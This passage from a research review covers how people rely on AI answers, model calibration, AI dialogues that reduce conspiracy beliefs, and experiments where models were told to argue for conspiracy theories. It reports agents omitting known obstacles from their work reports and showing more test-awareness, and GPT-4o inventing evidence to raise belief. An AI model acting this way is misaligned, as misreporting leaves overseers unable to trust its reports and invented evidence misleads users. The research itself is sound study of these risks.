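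However, matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

This is to be expected of readers who know little about the subject. If a model's answer has a 40% chance of being right, the other three options average 20% each, so someone with no knowledge of the subject should still choose the model's answer. Learning that the answer is doubtful is useful mainly if she can look it up, ask somebody else or put off the decision.

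### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources let people look answers up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of links with 308 Americans, who each answered eight obscure yes-or-no or two-choice questions. For each question, they saw one reply from an invented chatbot, also called Theta, and half of the replies were wrong. The reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

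| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. When people saw only Theta's answers, they accepted more wrong ones than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

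Explanations led people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong, while sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If those figures held for other systems, adding an explanation would raise accuracy overall whenever the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Most chatbots easily exceed that on everyday questions, so giving both sources and an explanation would usually produce the most correct answers.

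Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one for every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they opened a source and 24.2% when they didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the links may not account for the whole difference. After opening a source, participants still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

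Some explanations contradicted themselves, which readers could notice without checking an outside source. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three explanations had contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

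ChatGPT produced these contradictions itself, unlike those in the later experiment with Theta. Kim and colleagues found them in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and none of the 12 for right ones. A contradiction was therefore a good reason to doubt an answer, but its absence was only weak reassurance, because nine of the wrong answers also had explanations without one.

Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it did.

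But asking might not have helped them much. Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then repeat the task with suggested follow-up questions, such as how confident it was or why it might be wrong. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### How sure models say they are

Chatbot users usually cannot see a model's internal probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The questions covered trivia, science, logic and reading comprehension, and some required the models to judge answers written in advance. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

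This average hides errors in both directions, as most of the models were overconfident on difficult logic problems and underconfident on easier science questions. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the chance that their guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers calculated the true chance from official American life tables.

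For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Their confidence changed too little with difficulty. A user who subtracted nine points from every confidence figure to correct for the average overconfidence would still trust the hard guesses too much, and would underrate the easy ones by even more than the models did.

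Models that reason at length before answering did far better on this test. The five reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. For the six ordinary chat models, confidence averaged 66.5% and the chance of being right was 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

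Michael and colleagues compare this to how people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. But several of the chat models were smaller or older, which may account for some of the difference. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data. Good calibration on lifespans does not guarantee good calibration on a legal question, for which no such table exists.

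### Whose answer it is

A model's confidence can also depend on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six openly available models a question and a possible answer, then asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's.

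The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". The difference varied greatly between models. When giving a percentage, the larger Qwen3 model was 35 points more confident in answers that appeared to be its own, while the larger Llama 3.1 model was less than two points more confident.

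Sycophancy alone should have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace most of the models' poor calibration to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. On average, this training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but increased calibration error by about 0.13.

As a simple remedy, they propose presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. This improved calibration in their tests, but the tests favoured anything that lowered confidence. The models had to judge all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, and a model that always said 25% would have been perfectly calibrated. In ordinary use, people ask about the answer the model chose, which is right much more often, so the remedy might make a model underconfident.

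### Turning a probability into words

Even a model with an accurate estimate has to express it in words that readers will understand. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this step separately by giving nine models lists of 100 predicted probabilities for an event such as a flood. For each list, the models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was.

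Two estimates can give the same probability but differ in how certain they are. A forecaster might put the chance of a flood at 30% after studying a century of records or after a glance at the sky, and the second estimate is much less certain.

The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving some phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The scores did not improve when the researchers gave the models summary figures that they would otherwise have had to work out from the list.

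The low certainty scores may be partly due to the test. Even in the least certain cases, the predicted probabilities had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so calling nearly all of them "somewhat certain" was not clearly wrong. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead scored certainty by the spread of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

Matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence mainly requires choosing the right phrases for likelihood. GPT-5.4 used these phrases in ways close to the meanings experts give them. For a model of that quality, making an accurate estimate may be harder than putting it into words. The other models made larger errors and tended to overstate how likely events were, so their explanations could sound too sure even if the underlying estimates were accurate.

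### What a model leaves out of its report

AI systems increasingly carry out whole tasks, such as repairing a program or preparing accounts, and then report what they did. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual calibration tests, which come from classification tests, miss much of what matters in such tasks. The system has to decide repeatedly whether to act, gather more evidence, check a result or ask for help.

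The final report explains why the user should accept the work, but it can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true. For example, an assistant might write that it has reconciled a company's accounts for the year without mentioning that the file for March was missing. The reader would see no contradiction or doubtful wording that might reveal the omission.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report on these two models, which describes them as more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which announced the models in November 2026, reports that both omitted such obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. Better calibration would not solve this problem, because "known" means the models had the information and did not pass it on.

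Omissions also make a report without warnings weaker evidence that the job is sound. Suppose an obstacle spoils 20 out of 100 jobs. If one system mentions 90% of these obstacles, users get 82 reports without a warning, and about 98% of those jobs are sound. If another mentions only half, they get 90 such reports, and about 89% of the jobs are sound. A user who learned from the first system to trust reports without warnings would accept ten spoiled jobs from the second, compared with two from the first.

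OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to. Since October 2026, the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has also listed honesty and transparency among five central values, and a report that hides a missing file falls short of both.

It is hard to know how often such omissions happen in ordinary use. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and he expects test results to become more misleading. Users can ask an agent to list every file it could not open and every check it did not run, but they still need a separate record of the agent's actions to find out whether the list is complete.

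## What makes a refutation reduce belief in an unsupported claim

A refutation explains why a claim someone has already heard is false or unsupported. Conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people, are some of the hardest claims to refute, because a believer can take missing evidence as a sign that the plotters hid it. Earlier attempts to change such beliefs had mostly small effects. Many psychologists concluded that people hold these beliefs to meet a need, such as feeling in control, and that facts would therefore not change their minds.

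Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier refutations had often failed because their facts were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may rely on different evidence. A language model can draw on information about almost every theory, so it can answer the reasons a particular person gives.

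### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

In the experiments, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people whose rating was at least 50.

The researchers then passed the participant's reasons and rating to the model and told it to argue against the theory. The participant and the model exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and then the participant rated the same sentence again. A control group talked to the model about firefighters, American health care, or cats and dogs.

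In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.4% among people who discussed their theory and by 1.0% in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19.4% and 2.9%. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change from their ratings just after the conversation. If everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, compared with 16.8.

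Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a selection of conversations and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. If these claims were a random sample, the true share of false claims could still be about 2%, but the model clearly did not rely on made-up claims to persuade people.

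Only 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and the change in their belief differed significantly from that of people who named other theories. This suggests that the conversations did more than spread doubt, but the evidence comes from only a couple of dozen people. Other researchers have had some success using models to argue for conspiracy theories.

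### Removing one ingredient at a time

These conversations combined evidence with politeness, length, personal attention and any authority people grant to a machine. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,290 believers, changing one element at a time to find out which mattered.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
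|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people and not try to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
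| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. The model's messages still described the participant's theory as false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings. In 91% of these conversations, the model's first message included a request to think of the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

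Such appeals probably failed because they contained no evidence against the theory. The victims of September 11 deserve sympathy whether or not the American government planned the attacks, so a believer who agrees with the whole appeal still has no reason to change his mind about who was responsible.

The 2025 version of *Just the Facts* described persuasion without evidence as having a null effect. In the 2026 version, belief fell by a statistically significant 3.8 points, but this experiment had no control group. In a second experiment, people who discussed an unrelated topic lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. If a control group in the first experiment would have done the same, persuasion without evidence lowered belief by only two or three points.

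The other results are less precise than they look in the table, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. The AI's apparent neutrality or friendly manner might therefore have had a small effect that the researchers missed. The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, reasoning and sources together, so the experiment cannot show which of them people needed.

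A large amount of information does not seem to have been necessary. The short replies had about half as many words as the usual ones and two-thirds as many factual claims, yet belief fell by at least as much. People who had already heard many arguments against their theory responded as strongly as people who had not. Costello and colleagues think that finding the right counterevidence for each person may be what matters, but they have not tested this directly.

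The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary to reduce belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. After adjusting for the control group, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. The true figure could be between 58% and 101%, so letting participants reply may help somewhat.

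### Answering the reason a person gives

Suppose a man sees the American flag apparently waving in photographs from the Moon, where there is no wind, and concludes that the landings were faked. Someone refuting this could explain that a horizontal rod held out the flag's top edge and that the ripples are creases in the cloth. They could add that the flag did swing in the film while the astronauts were working the pole into the ground, and kept swinging for a while because there was no air to slow it down. This addresses his evidence and gives him a better explanation of what he saw.

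The likelihood ratio shows why this works. Suppose he would give the theory a 10% chance before seeing the flag. He thinks a flag would look like that 90% of the time in a draughty film studio but only 5% of the time on the Moon. The ratio of 18 raises his belief to 67%. Once he knows about the rod and the creases, he expects the flag to look that way just as often on the Moon as in a studio, so the ratio falls to 1 and his belief goes back to 10%.

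Suppose a man thinks there is a 67% chance that the Moon landings were faked, and one of his reasons is that the flag seems to wave. A label that says only "False" doesn't explain the flag. If he thinks the people who wrote the label are right 70% of the time, his belief falls to 46%. If he thinks they are part of the plot and would call the theory false even if it were true, his belief stays at 67%. Explaining why the photographs show no stars also leaves it at 67%, because the missing stars were not one of his reasons.

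Believers' reasons vary so much that a refutation written in advance will often fail to address them. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues asked people why they believed theories about Jews. According to one, known as the Great Replacement, Jews are secretly replacing white Christians with other groups. In the study, 112 people made claims in support of this theory, and 60% of those claims were each made by only one person.

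Even a refutation that addresses the right evidence may fail if it rules out one cause without supplying another. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which people read that a waterworks shut down after a company dumped toxic chemicals and killed the fish. They then read that nothing incriminated the company, which had complied with all the rules. Many still blamed it. The correction had not given them another explanation for the dead fish, such as a heatwave that depleted the oxygen in the water.

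### Labels with and without reasons

A label can reduce belief in a claim even without an explanation. In one experiment in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the word "False" on a social media post lowered belief in its claims by 0.23 standard deviations.

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) found that an explanation added a modest amount to the effect of a flag. The researchers showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading, and asked how misleading each one was. On the misleading posts, some people saw only a flag saying that either experts or ordinary users had judged the post misleading. Others saw a note by ordinary users explaining what was wrong.

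On a scale from 0 to 100, expert flags raised ratings of the misleading posts by 7.1 points, user flags by 6.0 and explanatory notes by 9.6. The fairest comparison is between flags and notes from ordinary users, and there the explanation added 3.6 points. People also trusted the notes more than either kind of flag. However, the researchers chose notes that people with differing views had already rated as helpful, so a typical note might do less well.

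Hsu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Is Explanation the Cure?*, found no clear benefit from explanations over warnings. They asked 215 people to judge real and false news claims before seeing any correction, soon afterwards, and again a day or two later. Some people saw a stop sign with a warning on the false claims, while others saw a one-sentence explanation written by GPT-4 in place of the warning text.

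| Shown with false claims | False claims judged correctly before | Soon after | A day or two later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| Warning | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| Explanation | 41% | 77% | 69% |

The differences between the warning and the explanation could easily be due to chance. But GPT-4's sentences explained little. They followed a fixed pattern, stating how the claim would have to change to be correct without giving evidence for the change. Readers could also already see what to conclude from the stop sign beside each sentence. Hsu and colleagues suspect that many people reacted to the sign and did not read the text.

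The researchers also supplied the claims in that experiment, and few participants can have built their own case for them. A label may be enough for someone with only a vague impression that a claim is true, but someone with reasons for believing it needs those reasons answered. The experiment on antisemitic theories fits this idea. One group of believers read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. A conversation that gave counterevidence lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a chat about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the statement, so the statement alone lowered belief by about 4 points more than the chat. But the conversation also took more time and attention than reading the statement, which could account for part of its advantage.

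Even a short refutation can work better than a simple retraction. Siebert and Siebert cite two studies in which refutations of up to 140 characters, the old limit for a tweet, reduced the influence of false tweets more than retractions alone did.

The benefit of supplying the true version may also last longer. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, belief in false headlines rose again after every kind of correction. After a delay, belief was lowest among people whose correction had given both the false detail and the true one, each labelled as such. The advantage over giving only the false detail was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. According to *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, which found no single best format, refutations can repeat the false claim.

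### Whether it matters who seems to be speaking

If people give up a conspiracy theory because of the evidence, they should do so whether the evidence seems to come from a machine or a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that they were talking to an expert, and had the model write in a more human style for some.

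Neither change made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other unfounded claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The word "expert" does not rule out a machine, and of the people who were supposedly talking to an expert, 21% suspected an AI and 45% wrote about a human. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

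A newer experiment on COVID-19, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. Belief fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student, although the model had the same instructions in both cases. The researchers had expected people to be more open to correction from an AI because it would not judge them. People rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference.

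The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, but nobody from the AI group for the same reason. This is a weakness because the excluded people may have been more sceptical in general, although their initial beliefs were similar to those of the people who stayed. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health may be a more sensitive topic than most conspiracy theories, and that people may have grown warier of AI since the earlier study.

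The source matters to some extent. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people were less likely to find a model persuasive if they had reason to think it was politically biased. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. But those with fairly low trust still lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the control group. Trust in AI seems to make a good refutation more effective, but it doesn't seem to be the reason the refutation works.

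### Old prejudices and new rumours

A belief that comes with a prejudice might be harder to change, because evidence against the belief doesn't change the dislike behind it. Rabb and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a study of 1,224 people who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 13.1 points relative to the control group, close to the 12.3 and 16.8 points in the original experiments. The fall was smaller among the quarter of participants who believed antisemitic theories most strongly.

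Among people who discussed their theory, the average belief rating fell from 82.3 to 67.4 after the discussion and was 70.3 a month later. The control group's belief had also fallen by then, so some of the overall drop would have happened anyway. The researchers estimate that about half of the immediate effect remained.

The conversations did not significantly change how favourably participants as a whole saw Jews. Among the 266 who had started with an unfavourable view, ratings rose 7.3 points more than in the control group, on a 100-point scale. A direct comparison of the groups a month later found no significant difference in their views of Jews, so it is unclear how much correcting the theory reduced the prejudice.

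Rumours about a recent event present a different problem, because little evidence exists yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each run within days of a shooting. One followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial views about it. The other followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042.

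Participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini, discussed cats and dogs with it, or read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting. The table shows how much further belief fell in the first group than in the other two.

| Event | Compared with cats and dogs | Compared with the list of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump, July 2024 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Killing of Kirk, September 2025 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |

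The list lowered belief by only about one point, although all its facts were accurate. It could not address each reader's particular reasons for believing the claim. Reading it was also less demanding than a conversation of at least five rounds, so fitting the facts to the person does not fully explain the difference.

In conversations about the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, Gemini relied less on evidence than models had when discussing older theories. It more often urged caution while facts were missing, recommended credible sources and asked questions. One typical argument was that incomplete information does not prove a cover-up. In the conversations about Kirk, where more was known, its arguments were similar to those models had used against older theories.

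Urging caution would also reduce belief in a real plot that was only starting to emerge. This can still be a correction, because someone who is 80% sure of a cover-up a week after a shooting, without good evidence, is too sure even if the cover-up turns out to be real. But the experiments cannot show whether Gemini would also have reduced belief in a theory that the early evidence supported.

A model's knowledge of recent events is also limited. In 34 conversations about Kirk, Gemini wrongly denied that he had been murdered. Only seven of these conversations were with people included in the analysis of beliefs, and excluding those seven did not materially change the immediate results. Still, such a denial could reinforce the suspicions of someone who already suspects a cover-up.

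There is weak evidence that the conversations made people more careful about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police caught another gunman on his property. People who had discussed their theory about the first attempt were less likely to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. But conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

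### Questions without counterevidence

A chatbot could also avoid the need for facts by getting people to examine their own reasons. In a style of conversation called street epistemology, the questioner asks how someone came to hold a belief and how reliable that method is, without arguing against the belief. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a chatbot that did this and tested it in a survey of 2,036 Americans.

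One group of believers in a conspiracy theory talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then their doubts. Two other groups wrote down either their reasons or their doubts in a text box. Belief fell slightly in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, so the chatbot had no detectable benefit over writing alone. Among the third of participants most prone to conspiracy thinking, no method had a significant effect.

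Even the small falls in belief may not be due entirely to reflection. The researchers chose a theory that each person had rated at least 6 out of 10, and people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time. Every group did some kind of reflection, so the researchers could not measure the size of this drift in an untreated group.

Another group wrote down their doubts about ordinary claims about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief fell about as much as belief in conspiracy theories did. People can find something to doubt in almost any belief if asked. Unless they also get evidence about whether a belief is true, they are likely to become less sure of their sound beliefs as well as their mistaken ones.

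## Whether the same methods can spread false beliefs equally well

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI almost always argued for the true side. Belief may have fallen because the evidence was true, or because a language model can argue well for anything. Some researchers think facts persuade people, which should favour the truth because it usually has more and better facts behind it. They would expect an AI system to be better at refuting a false theory than at promoting it, especially if it has to use accurate evidence. Others think readers cannot tell real evidence from invented evidence, and would expect a system that is free to invent it to argue as persuasively for false claims as for true ones.

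### Arguing for and against the same theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a language model can spread false beliefs as effectively as it corrects them, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people whose belief was between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. This made the test fairer, because a firm believer's score can fall much further than it can rise. The model then argued for the theory with about half of the participants and against it with the rest. A separate AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

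The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first (1,092 people) used a version without its safeguards, and the second (814 people) used the standard version. The researchers allowed the model to lie in both. In the third (818 people), they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table counts a claim as false if the fact-checker scored its accuracy below 40 out of 100.

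| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for the theory | Change in belief, arguing against it | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, allowed to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, allowed to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could lie, it raised belief in a theory about as much as it lowered belief. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. After standard GPT-4o invented evidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, one participant's confidence in this claim rose from 49% to 99%.

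The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promoting a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while refuting it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

People could not have relied on their impressions of the model to tell when it was misleading them. They rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and considered it about equally unbiased in both cases. Their trust in AI also rose more after it had misled them. Costello and colleagues point out that everyone had chosen a theory they found partly credible, so a model that promoted it was also agreeing with them.

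Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99% confident about the chemicals ended at 10%.

The new beliefs were therefore easy to correct, but the conditions were ideal. The correction came within minutes, answered the exact claims that had misled people, and followed an admission of deceit. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get any of this. Because the researchers corrected everyone immediately, as ethics required, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The effects of the refutations in the 2024 experiments lasted at least two months.

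### What an accuracy rule changes

Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote theories by roughly two-thirds but hardly affected its ability to refute them. When it could lie, standard GPT-4o made false claims five times as often when arguing for a theory as when arguing against it, so the instruction probably removed much of the case for the theory and almost none of the case against it. This can give the truth an advantage even if readers don't notice any lies.

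Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory. An earlier version of the paper by Costello and colleagues reports an average rise of 4.8 points under the accuracy rule and counts about 15% of the conversations as failures of this kind. In these conversations, the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to cite accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.8, belief in the other conversations must have risen by about 8 points, compared with about 12 for the standard model without the rule. A model that keeps to the facts while arguing for a false theory can therefore still increase belief in it, though by less.

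People can be misled with true statements alone if the facts are chosen for what they suggest and their context is left out, which psychologists call paltering. For example, no plane hit 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed on September 11. Someone who hears only this may suspect explosives, because they haven't heard the ordinary explanation that fires burned in the building for hours. A fact-checker would still find the claim about the plane accurate. The experiment by Batista and Griffiths misled people in a similar way, with number sequences that were true but selectively chosen.

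An accuracy rule also works only if whoever runs the model wants one. The fourth experiment tested newer models from four developers, again allowing them to lie. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so developers can build in such refusals. But Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth across the models that did argue, and someone refused by one model can try another.

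In the same experiment, people wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory made the posts much more accurate, whereas arguments for it had little effect. People may be more reluctant to share a new suspicion than a refutation. If they behave the same way on real platforms, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less easily from person to person than corrections.

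### Wrong explanations of news headlines

A misleading explanation can be short. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Some people saw only a label calling the headline true or false, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Both kinds of feedback were sometimes wrong.

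Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding wrong explanations to the labels increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Both groups saw wrong labels, so the additional effect came from the explanations.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional, but people's starting points could also account for the difference. Someone who gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. In the conspiracy experiments, where people started near the middle of the scale, true and false arguments had similar effects. The results for headlines are therefore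 good evidence that a wrong explanation does more harm than a wrong label, but weaker evidence that lies are more persuasive than the truth.

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning they would not have established the verdict even if true. For the false headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis, "Vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other industry" is a valid reason, although it is false. "Freeze-drying vaccines uses energy" is an invalid reason, because many things use energy without being the leading cause of climate change.

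Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones. Explanations had added about that much to the effect of a wrong label, so people seem to have given the invalid ones little weight. On true headlines, the difference was similar (0.31 points) but not statistically significant. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but they did not test whether this works. Even someone who reasons perfectly would accept the claim about vaccine factories unless they knew it was false. Newer models also probably write fewer obviously invalid arguments than GPT-3 did.

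No personal trait clearly protected people. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly harder to mislead. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong labels, but trust did not change how much the explanations added to the effect. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

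### When people resist a false argument

Knowing the right answer might still help people in a conversation, where they can object and ask questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants answered alone, said how sure they were, and then spent up to five minutes discussing some of the questions with an adviser. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for a particular answer.

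The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the person. The model changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The difference depended on how sure people were beforehand.

| How sure people were at first | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

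Unsure people were as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. People who were 90% sure of a right answer resisted better, but most still gave it up. Confidence was also a poor guide to when to resist, because 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. When the adviser gave only a one-line hint with no discussion, confident people were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

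Conversation may give true answers an advantage because some false answers are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days is half its final size. The answer is day 9, the day before the last doubling. Models instructed to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of these conversations. But GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations in the fourth experiment, partly because the researchers had removed this question and another that had caused many concessions. Newer models may also be better at sticking to a false position.

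People are less reliable than the models at persuading others of something false. Human advisers succeeded only 26% of the time when they had to argue against an answer that they and the other person both correctly believed, compared with 74% when both had been wrong and the adviser had to argue for the truth. In the same experiment, the models had no significant advantage over people when they argued for the truth.

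People did not learn to distrust a model that gave wrong answers unless they were told that the answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants had four conversations with a model that was either always right or always wrong. In a fifth conversation, the model argued against a correct answer that they were confident about. Without feedback on the earlier answers, it changed their minds 48% of the time if it had always been wrong and 38% if it had always been right, a difference that was not statistically significant. With feedback, it changed their minds 21% of the time if it had always been wrong and 67% if it had always been right.

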